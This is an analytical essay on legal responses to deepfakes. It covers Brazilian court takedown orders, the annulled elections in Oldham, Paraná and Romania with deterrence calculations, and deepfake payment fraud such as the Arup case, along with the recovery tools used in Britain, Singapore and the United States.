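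The 72-hour ban may still cover the cartoon, since its text refers to all new synthetic content showing a candidate and makes no exception for labelled content. The court argues that prevention matters most when there is no time to reply. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques also defended preventive measures. The damage is limited because the ban is short, and a satirist can publish the same cartoon on Wednesday and leave it up. But the ban does prevent AI satire of anything that happens on Friday.

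### One court with several jobs

The TSE writes the rules, orders removals, judges the disputes and fines those who disobey. Nunes Marques drafted the 2026 resolution and later signed the order of 21 October. According to training material from TRE-MT, the electoral court of Mato Grosso state, lower judges must follow the TSE's rulings when they deal with false claims about the voting system, and they can order the removal of such claims without waiting for a complaint. A mistake by the TSE can therefore spread through the lower courts.

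Two days before the run-off, Nunes Marques had to deny suspending political channels. *Nunes Marques diz que pediu reforço às big techs e nega suspensão* (Grandi, 2026) reports his explanation that the court had asked technology companies to make an extra effort to treat the candidates equally. The full TSE also reviewed and confirmed the urgent orders against Meta, so they did not depend on one justice alone.

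Individual orders offer some reassurance about political bias. Jair Bolsonaro appointed both Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court. Mendonça's August order helped Bolsonaro's son, but Nunes Marques's October order helped Lula. A few prominent orders cannot show that thousands of decisions were fair. Publishing the complaint, the reasons and the time of removal for every order would make it much easier for outsiders to check.

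People whose posts are removed also need a way to challenge the decision. The 2026 resolution requires platforms to explain removals and allow an appeal, but only for certain categories, such as attacks on the voting system and political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues welcome the rule but consider it much too narrow.

India gives more of this power to the government. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or a notice from an authorised official, down from 36. The rule applies all year and covers far more than election deepfakes. Such a short deadline leaves platforms little time to question a notice, even one from a government that the content criticises.

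### Private messages and foreign authors

Brazil's campaign rules do not apply to private or restricted-group messages that recipients have agreed to receive. This protects private conversation but leaves a large gap in a country where political material circulates widely on WhatsApp. Broadcast channels are harder to classify, and in 2026 the TSE had to consider when a WhatsApp channel counted as part of a campaign. Deleting a public post also doesn't remove copies that people have already saved and sent to friends.

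South Korean police promised to trace how fakes spread and to punish both their creators and the first people to share them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The threat may deter a local campaign worker, but an author in another country can usually ignore it. Brazil relies more on platforms because they can delete a foreigner's post without knowing who made it.

Platforms can be foreign too. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide on 30 August 2024, after the company defied its orders and failed to appoint a legal representative in the country. The court lifted the block on 8 October, after X complied. By then, millions of lawful users had been without the service for more than five weeks, including on the day of the first round of municipal elections.

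## Taking the office away: Oldham 2010, Paraná 2021 and Romania 2024

A fine leaves a dishonest winner in office, but some courts can take the office away by voiding the result, disqualifying the winner, or both. Minnesota's forfeiture clause provides for this penalty in deepfake cases. Courts have imposed similar penalties for older kinds of deception in Oldham, in the north of England, and in the Brazilian state of Paraná. In Romania, a court annulled a presidential election before anyone could take office.

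No court is known to have voided an election because of a deepfake. The Oldham case involved printed leaflets and the Paraná case involved a politician talking into a camera, and neither involved AI. The Romanian ruling mentions AI but does not identify any fake.

| | Oldham 2010 | Paraná 2021 | Romania 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct, as the court found it | False leaflets about a rival | Live broadcast falsely claiming rigged voting machines | Unmarked online promotion and undeclared spending |
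| Days from vote to annulment | 183 | 1,117 | 12 |
| Time the winner spent in office | About six months | 1,000 days | None |
| What replaced the result | A by-election in one constituency | A new count without the winner's votes | A new national election |

### Oldham: a majority of 103

Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament since 1997, kept his seat in Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes on 6 May 2010. His leaflets had accused Elwyn Watkins, the Liberal Democrat who came second, of courting violent Muslim extremists. They also said Watkins had refused to condemn death threats against Woolas, according to Local Government Lawyer.

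The High Court of Justice's *R (Woolas) v The Parliamentary Election Court* (2010) explains that since 1895 it has been an "illegal practice" in Britain to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election. The rule is now section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. A person who believed the statement on reasonable grounds has a defence. If an election court of two High Court judges finds the winner guilty, the election is automatically void. The judges do not have to decide whether the false statement changed the result, so losing the office is an act-based sanction.

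Watkins brought his case on 27 May, and the trial took four days in September. On 5 November the judges found Woolas guilty over three statements, two of which he had not believed and one of which he had no reasonable grounds for believing. They declared that his election "is void", according to BBC News' *Phil Woolas election re-run judgement*, and their finding barred him from the House of Commons for three years.

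Woolas challenged the decision. In December the High Court ruled that one statement, about whether Watkins had kept a promise to live in the constituency, concerned his politics rather than his personal character. The other two statements were enough to keep Woolas out of Parliament.

Labour's new candidate, Debbie Abrahams, won the by-election on 13 January 2011, beating Watkins by 3,558 votes. Woolas had lost his seat, but Labour kept it with a much larger majority, and Watkins, whom Woolas had lied about, never won it.

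Candidates can also use section 106 before the vote, by asking a court for an injunction against repeating a false statement. They need only prima facie proof that the statement is false, meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody rebutted it. In ordinary libel cases, English judges usually refuse such an order before trial if the publisher says it can prove the statement true.

This power would suit a late-campaign deepfake in which a candidate confesses to taking a bribe, since that is a false statement about the candidate's personal conduct. Another part of the section bans false announcements that a candidate has withdrawn, if they are meant to help someone else win. Fake videos made that claim about Catherine Connolly in Ireland and Silvia Lospennato in Buenos Aires.

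However, such an injunction is weak against late or anonymous posts for the same reasons an American court order is. The low standard of proof also makes it easier for a candidate to suppress a genuine recording.

In *Watkins v Woolas* (2010), the election court found the law compatible with free speech because lies about a candidate's character can distort voters' choice. The law protects speakers mainly through its narrow scope. It does not cover false claims about a rival's policies, so it probably would not cover a deepfake of a candidate promising to abolish pensions.

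### Paraná: 1,000 days in office

Fernando Francischini, a federal congressman running for Paraná's state assembly, went live on Facebook at 4:38 p.m. on 7 October 2018, 22 minutes before the polls closed. He told viewers he had official documents showing that two voting machines were rigged. No document showed this. Officials had replaced two faulty machines, and an audit later found nothing wrong. According to the TSE's *Recurso Ordinário Eleitoral nº 0603975-98*, the broadcast had more than 70,000 live viewers and six million views by 12 November.

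Francischini won a seat with 427,749 votes, 7.51% of the total. Prosecutors sued to remove him, but the regional electoral court cleared him by a majority. Two of its judges said there was no proof that the broadcast had helped him in the election.

On appeal, the TSE reversed that decision on 28 October 2021. It based its ruling on how serious the claims were and how many people they reached, without considering how many votes they had won. The court took away Francischini's seat and barred him from running for eight years, counted from 2018. Congresso em Foco described him as the first Brazilian deputy to lose a seat for spreading false news. One of the seven judges, Carlos Horbach, dissented. According to O Popular, he thought the conduct was wrong but had not done enough to undermine the election's legitimacy.

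By then he had served 1,000 days of a 1,461-day term, or 68%. Kassio Nunes Marques, the Supreme Court justice who later drafted Brazil's 2026 deepfake rules, gave him the seat back on 2 June 2022, but Congresso em Foco reports that a panel of the same court removed him again on 7 June.

The penalty also affected other politicians and voters. Brazil elects state deputies by proportional representation, so a popular candidate's votes help to elect others from the same party. The TSE cancelled all of Francischini's votes and ordered a new count, after which four new deputies took their seats, according to Brasil de Fato. That means three of his colleagues also lost their seats. Unlike voters in Oldham, the 427,749 people who had voted for Francischini did not get to choose again.

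The ruling did not deter President Jair Bolsonaro. On 18 July 2022, 41 days after Francischini lost his seat for the second time, Bolsonaro told foreign ambassadors that Brazil's voting system was unreliable. He lost the election that October, so the TSE had no office to take from him when it ruled in June 2023. It barred him from running until 2030.

### Romania: the evidence in December 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European reformer, came second by fewer than 3,000 votes. On 2 December the Constitutional Court decided not to annul the round, as Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) points out. Four days later it annulled the entire election, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had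 begun voting in it.

Between those decisions, the authorities declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. According to stiripesurse.ro's *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections*, the notes put the funding for Georgescu's TikTok campaign at one million euros. They also described cyberattacks by a state-backed group on computer systems that supported the election.

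The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) does not rely on the cyberattacks. It gives three main reasons:

- social media platforms promoted one candidate heavily, in a way that got around election law;
- his campaign material lacked the markings that the law requires on election advertising; and
- he declared campaign spending of zero, which did not fit the scale of the campaign.

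The spending declaration is the strongest evidence, because anyone can compare declared spending of zero with a large national campaign. The TikTok evidence is weaker because a candidate can become popular there through paid promotion, real enthusiasm or both, and the court did not estimate in its ruling how many votes each produced.

### What part did AI play?

OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research centre, says that according to the court, Georgescu used digital technologies and artificial intelligence for manipulation. But in the ruling, the court attributes that claim to the declassified notes, and adds that candidates and parties should use AI openly. The ruling does not identify any AI program or deepfake, or describe any AI-made content.

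The court does say in its ruling that the campaign abused the platforms' algorithms. AI may therefore have mattered mainly through the software that recommends videos to users, though the court did not examine how that software worked. *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Ilie, 2026) reports that Simina Tănăsescu, one of the nine judges who made the decision and now the court's president, said in November 2026 that the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI. The case provides useful evidence about voiding an election but very little about generative AI.

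### The evidence since

Critics soon disputed the claim that Russia had arranged Georgescu's success. Brussels Signal (2025) quotes Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, saying that the documents offered "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had found that one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu came from the National Liberal Party, a rival. The party denied meaning to help him.

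President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, says in Agerpres' *Nicușor Dan* (2026) that the annulment did not rest directly on Russian interference, and that it made no legal difference whether a state or someone else was behind the online campaign. He also says that Russia did try to manipulate the vote, and that a 2025 report by the prosecutor general proves its influence.

That answers part of Elefteriu's criticism, because undeclared spending breaks the law wherever the money comes from. But many Romanians understood the annulment as a response to a Russian attack. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) notes that there is still no full official account of who intervened, how, and on what scale. Dan promises a report on Russian influence, but Elbers (2026), in *2024*, says that Dan's office may not publish one on the annulment itself.

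In August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The charges concern actions against the constitutional order. Prosecutors say the group planned violent unrest after the annulment, so a conviction would not prove that the TikTok campaign had broken the law.

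### When may a court annul an election?

The Venice Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the Council of Europe's member states, published general standards seven weeks after the ruling. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulment as a last resort and sets several conditions:

- the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome;
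- the court must give adequate reasons, based on clearly established facts and not on secret intelligence alone;
- the people affected must be able to present their views and evidence; and
- the law must limit the judges' discretion.

According to Lupășteanu (2025), in *The power of constitutional courts to invalidate elections should be limited*, the Commission also says that courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules. The Council of Europe stresses in *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) that the Commission did not rule on whether Romania had met these standards. The news site Romania Insider compared the ruling with the standards itself, in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, and thought it had breached most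 of them.

The condition about the outcome is probably the easiest for the Romanian court to meet. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, and a million-euro campaign for someone who had been polling in single digits might have won him that many votes. The condition about hearing the people affected is much harder to meet. The court acted on its own initiative, opened the file and decided the case on the same day, and the ruling records no evidence or argument from either finalist. The public could read the declassified notes, but nobody had tested them in a hearing.

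The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without settling any of this, because the treaty right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, not a presidency.

The election court in Oldham heard witnesses and took 183 days. The Romanian court took two days from the declassification of the notes and kept Georgescu from taking office. Speed makes the penalty much stronger because the winner gets no time in office, but it gave the Romanian judges far less opportunity to find out whether the allegations were true.

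### The repeat election

Both finalists condemned the annulment. Lasconi accused the court of leading the country into anarchy, and Georgescu called the ruling an official coup (Cristescu, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*). Tens of thousands of people marched against the annulment in Bucharest in January 2025. In March, election officials rejected Georgescu's new candidacy, and some of his supporters clashed with police.

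George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round of the repeat election on 4 May with about 41% of the vote. He and Georgescu had won about 37% between them in November, so the annulment had not visibly reduced support for nationalists. Dan beat Simion with almost 54% in the run-off on 18 May, 163 days after the ruling.

The court cancelled the first-round votes of more than nine million people, including those who had voted for candidates accused of no wrongdoing. The annulment also extended the outgoing president's term because, under the constitution, a president stays in office until a successor takes the oath. A government that expected to lose an election could therefore benefit from an annulment.

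Others soon asked for annulments too. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court of Romania (2025) considered a request to cancel the repeat election, based partly on a claim that dead people were still on the voting lists. The run-off went ahead, but losing candidates now have a precedent to cite, and each new request gives their supporters another reason to doubt the result.

The annulment is still disputed. Officials in Brussels defended it, while the Kremlin and the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised it, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in Novacovici and Hera's interview, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (2026). Some of the distrust would have existed without the annulment, since Georgescu's first-round success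 already showed how many Romanians had turned against the established parties.

### Why the threat restrains favourites

The calculation for Minnesota's clause assumed two level candidates, but the strength of the penalty depends on how likely a candidate was to win honestly. Let q now stand for the candidate's chance of winning without a fake, d for the increase that the fake brings, and v for the probability that a court takes the office away from a winner who used one. If removal is immediate, the candidate's chance of winning and keeping the office is (q + d)(1 − v). The fake does not pay when this is no greater than q, which means

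v ≥ d/(q + d)

If a candidate has a 48% chance of winning and a fake would add 2 points, the threat deters the fake when v is at least 0.02/0.50, or 4%. For an outsider with a 1% chance, v would have to be at least 0.02/0.03, or 67%. The outsider is harder to deter because they risk only a 1% chance to gain the same 2 points for which the favourite risks a 48% chance.

Slow courts weaken the threat of removal, because the winner serves part of the term first. If that part is a share s of the term, the threshold becomes d/[(q + d)(1 − s)]. The table shows this threshold for a fake that adds 2 points, using the shares of the term that Woolas and Francischini served.

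| Chance of winning without the fake | Immediate removal | Removal after 10% of the term (Woolas) | Removal after 68% of the term (Francischini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 20% | 9% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% | 29% | 32% | 91% |
| 1% | 67% | 74% | No probability is high enough |

In the last case, even certain removal does not deter the outsider. Their 1% chance of serving a full term becomes a 3% chance of serving 68% of one, which is worth about twice as much.

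Removal is very rare, even though these thresholds look low for favourites. According to the High Court of Justice, British courts heard 151 petitions alleging malpractice in parliamentary elections between 1870 and 1914, and 69 members lost their seats. From 1918 until Woolas's case, only seven petitions succeeded, while Britain held roughly 16,000 constituency contests at general elections. If one winner in 100 broke the rules, about 160 did, and v was about 4.4%. If one in 20 did, v was below 1%. Nobody knows how many winners cheated, so the rarity of these cases could mean that the law deterred cheating or that few people brought petitions.

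The candidate's belief about v also matters. Francischini's vote total suggests that he would have won easily without the broadcast, so d was close to zero and almost any chance of removal should have stopped him. But no Brazilian deputy had ever lost a seat for spreading false news. Woolas had only slightly more reason to worry, since the last substantial case about attacks on a candidate's character dated from 1911.

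A ban on running again can deter people whom the loss of a seat would not. Suppose a court can impose the ban on losers as well as winners. Let a be the value of the candidate's future campaigns as a share of the value of this office, and v the chance of losing both the seat and the right to run again. The threshold for v then falls to d/(q + d + a). For an outsider with a 1% chance of winning now, and future campaigns worth 20% of the office, the threshold drops from 67% to about 9%. The ban helps deter ambitious young politicians, but not someone who plans to run only once.

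Removal may deter the party less than the candidate. If removal leads to a by-election that the party has a 48% chance of winning with someone new, the threshold for deterring the party is about 7.7% instead of 4%. Labour's by-election win in 2011 shows that a party can lose little even after a court has found its candidate guilty of lying.

### Fakes by strangers

A law such as Minnesota's clause, which removes only candidates who took part in a deception, does not cover fakes made by independent supporters. A campaign could exploit this by encouraging fakes without asking for one in writing.

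British law partly closes this gap. A candidate can lose a seat over a false statement by someone working for the campaign if the candidate or election agent consented to it, or if it materially helped the candidate win. Brazil's law on abuse of power goes further. The TSE can remove a candidate who directly benefited from serious abuse, and can ban anyone who contributed to it from running. The Romanian court annulled the election without needing to know who had organised the online campaign. Unlike a fine, such an annulment can take away the benefit of a fake even when nobody finds its author.

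It also gives people a reason to make fakes that appear to help their opponents. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of winning and the favourite has an 80% chance. A supporter of the trailing candidate posts a deepfake that seems to come from the favourite's side. If the favourite wins, there is a 10% chance that a court voids the result and bars the favourite, and the trailing candidate then has an even chance in the repeat election. Even if the fake persuades no voters, it raises the trailing candidate's chance of taking office by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points, which is twice the gain from the consultant's clip in the invented campaign for governor.

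Requiring proof that the winner took part removes most of this incentive for sabotage, but it protects a winner whose allies keep the winner's involvement secret. Requiring proof that the fake affected the outcome also makes sabotage harder, but it turns the rule into a harm-based one. Courts could annul elections only when both the deception and its scale are clear, and ban the guilty person in other cases. That would avoid discarding other people's votes in those cases, but it would let the results of some dishonest elections stand.

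Neither limit would stop an author who cares more about damaging trust than about who wins, which may have been the motive behind the Slovak recording. Such an author would prefer an annulled election, months without a new president and crowds in the streets to a win for any candidate.

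## Deepfake payment fraud: delaying and recovering the money

Payment fraud is easier to undo than an election because a bank, the police or a court may have hours or days to stop stolen money before the thief can spend it.

### Arup: 15 transfers in a week

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said he had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but then joined a video meeting in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes.

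The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fraudsters also contacted staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more convincing. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He learned it was a fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024), about two weeks after the first message.

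Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said the loss had not affected its financial stability. No known public report since then mentions an arrest or the recovery of any money.

In a similar case, American authorities unsealed an indictment in November 2026 of three men accused of stealing $129 million with deepfakes of executives and lawyers. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the total in Australian dollars, reports that the scheme allegedly ran from 2024 to 2026. One victim, a hospital system in Missouri, lost $4.8 million. One of the men allegedly kept a script for persuading victims not to discuss the deal with colleagues, who might have exposed the fraud. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain during 2026, and the United States is still waiting for their extradition. If the charges are true, the group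 had up to two years to move the money before the first arrest.

### What recovery does to the benefit

Let R be the share of the stolen money that banks or the authorities take back before the thief can use it. As with removing a clip, this leaves a benefit of (1 − R)·B, and the fraud no longer pays when

c + p·F/(1+r)^T ≥ (1 − R)·B

If B is $1 million and R is 60%, the benefit falls to $400,000 before any penalty. With a 30% chance of paying a fine in two years, a 5% discount rate and negligible costs, the fine needed to deter the theft falls from about $3.7 million to about $1.5 million. Recovery also works against thieves who can't be identified or who own nothing, because it only requires finding the account that holds the money.

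Still, a fraudster who was sure of success would keep $400,000 for a week's work, so recovery at this rate would not deter them. Recovery matters more for fraudsters who fail most of the time. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds and brings in $1 million. Each attempt is then worth $20,000 on average, or $8,000 if 60% of the money is recovered. If an attempt costs $10,000 in research, software and payments to people who lend their bank accounts, recovery turns an average profit of $10,000 per attempt into a loss of $2,000.

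### Four ways to stop the money

| Tool | Who must act | How fast | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment hold (Britain) | The payer's bank | By the end of the business day after the payment order | Up to 72 more hours |
| Restriction order (Singapore) | A police officer, then the victim's banks | Before the victim sends the money | 30 days, with up to five extensions |
| Recall (United States) | The victim, both banks and the FBI | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for the FBI's international process | Depends on the banks and any court case |
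| Court freezing order | The victim or the government, then a judge | Before the money moves again | Until the court lifts it |

British banks must normally get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, explains that since 30 October 2024 they have been able to delay some payments if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The bank may take only as long as it needs to decide whether to pay, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), and it must tell the customer about the delay. The draft text in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) makes the bank liable for the consequences of a delay even if it never sends the payment.

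A hold helps only if someone uses the time to discover the fraud. If a bank had phoned Arup's employee during that week, he might have confirmed every transfer, because he thought he had seen his boss order them. A call to a second person at the company, on a number the bank already had, would have been a better check.

Under a law in force since 1 July 2025, Singapore's police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit if an officer reasonably believes that the person is about to send money to a scammer. They can do this even when the victim refuses to believe them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) says the order can also cover cash withdrawals meant for a scammer. Each order lasts up to 30 days, according to MustShareNews' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims* (2025).

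This is a severe power to use on someone who has done nothing wrong, and police have used it rarely. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten people had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time. Police lifted one order because the person no longer seemed to be at risk, but two others ended only because they reached the legal limit on extensions. The law covers only individuals, so it would not have helped Arup.

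A recall starts after the money has left the victim's account. In the United States, the victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An FBI team checks the complaint, contacts the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team can ask that bank to freeze it.

The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* explains that, for transfers abroad, the FBI works with its overseas offices and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that shares financial intelligence with other countries. According to *Wire Transfer Fraud*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, the transfer must be for at least $50,000 and no more than 72 hours old, and the bank must already have sent a recall notice.

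Two cases in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) show how one freeze can prevent another loss. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying property sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it. The government also filed a forfeiture suit, which asks a court to take the stolen money so that it can be returned to the victim.

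A victim can also go to court. English judges can freeze a suspected thief's assets without warning if the victim has a good case and there is a real risk that the assets will disappear. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2017), the High Court in London froze the assets of unidentified email fraudsters. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets just to secure a later award of damages. A victim who can trace particular stolen funds has a stronger claim.

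Judges can reasonably act on weaker evidence in payment fraud cases than in a dispute over a political clip, because a court that freezes an honest person's account by mistake can release the money later. English courts also usually make the claimant promise in advance to pay for any losses the freeze causes.

### How much money comes back?

In 2025 the FBI's team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million (58%) of it frozen. The table compares its results with those in Singapore and Britain. The rate for transfers abroad comes from subtracting the domestic figures in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* from the totals.

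| Who stopped the money | Period | Share frozen or recovered | Left for the thief from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, transfers within the United States | 2025 | 61% | $390,000 |
| FBI, transfers abroad | 2025 | 52% | $480,000 |
| Singapore police | January to June 2026 | 24% | $760,000 |
| British banks | First year from October 2024 | 16% | $840,000 |

The FBI's rates are much higher partly because they cover only cases that its team took on, which excludes many victims who reported too late or paid by other means. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, and the $679 million is 3.3% of that. For a fraudster who expects the average American result, R is therefore much closer to 3% than to 60%.

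Frozen money may also take a long time to reach the victim. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) calls S$97.7 million "recovered", but explains in a footnote that police had frozen this money, not returned it. The distinction matters a great deal to the victim but little for deterrence, because the thief loses the money either way.

The FBI's domestic rate has fallen from the 71% it reported for 2023. One possible reason is that the team now handles more cases in which criminals take over an account and send 50 or more payments to different banks at once. None of these rates is specific to deepfakes. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) notes that the FBI linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI. However, many victims would not know whether a voice or face was real.

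Officials agree that quick reporting helps recover money, though no one seems to have published recovery rates by length of delay. FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to recover money when someone reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours. Australian police returned A$45 million to businesses over three years, and iTnews' *Australian Federal Police claw back $45m lost to BEC scammers* says the successful cases were usually reported within 24 hours.

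Suppose Arup's transfers were spread evenly over seven days and the police heard about them as soon as the last one was sent. Only three-sevenths of the money, about $11 million, would have been sent within the previous 72 hours. A fraudster who keeps the victim deceived for another week can ensure that all the transfers are more than 72 hours old before the police hear about them.

### When the bank has to repay the victim

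Since 7 October 2024, Britain has also required banks and other payment firms to reimburse people tricked into making a domestic transfer, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Individuals, very small businesses and charities qualify unless they were very careless, but a company the size of Arup does not.

Reimbursing victims takes nothing from the thief. In the first year, firms reimbursed 65% of losses but recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims. The rule deters fraud only if the prospect of paying leads firms to block more of it.

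There is some evidence that it does. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator to study the rule's first year, found that losses to these scams were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. One firm said that its chief executive had ordered a review because of the new liability, and that it then began holding riskier payments.

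The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in 2023 might have improved without the rule, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. Frontier Economics therefore calls the rule a key driver of the fall but does not say how much of it the rule caused. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* goes further, describing the fall as "due to the policy".

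Frontier Economics found little sign that customers had become careless or invented claims, as critics had feared they would. This may be because only 24% of people in a survey had heard of the rule. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had made them up, though some suspected more cases than they could prove. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims with qualifying claims had received £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of what they had lost.

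### Honest payments and other routes

Banks that hold payments face the same problem as platforms that review clips. If 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's software holds 80 of those along with 0.1% of the honest payments, about 93% of the payments it holds will be honest. A family could lose the house they are buying if their payment is delayed three days, and interest on the money would not make up for that. In *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected*, the consumer group Which? supported Britain's 72-hour rule but warned against impeding legitimate payments.

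So far the harm seems modest. Frontier Economics found that firms mostly slowed riskier payments, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that overall use of Britain's instant payment system kept growing. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims.

Criminals can also switch to payments that are harder to stop. Reported losses from British scams that sent money abroad, which the reimbursement rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses, its net benefit would fall to between −£4 million and £8 million a year. That range already includes £18 million for prevented scams that victims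 would not yet have reported.

Thieves in Singapore seem to keep more of what they steal when they use cryptocurrency. In the first half of 2026, police froze cryptocurrency worth about 12% of what victims had lost in that form, compared with about 26% for other money. The comparison is rough, because thieves often convert stolen bank money into cryptocurrency later. In an October 2026 case, callers posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm persuaded its chief executive to send $36.3 million. Police seized millions, but the thieves had moved money to overseas accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). Some scammers in Singapore avoid transfers by having victims hand over cash or valuables in person.

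### Why nobody can recall a vote

A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer because its records show who sent the money, how much they sent and where it went. It can repay the victim with any money of the same value. A secret ballot leaves no such record, so even if a court knew that a deepfake had changed exactly 500 votes, it could not identify those votes and return them to the other candidate.

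Delaying an election is also harder than delaying a payment. A bank can hold one suspicious payment while millions of others go through, but officials would have to postpone the election for everyone because they cannot hold back only the voters who believed a fake. A repeat election lets people vote again, but months later, with different candidates or different news, and someone can release another fake two days before that vote too.
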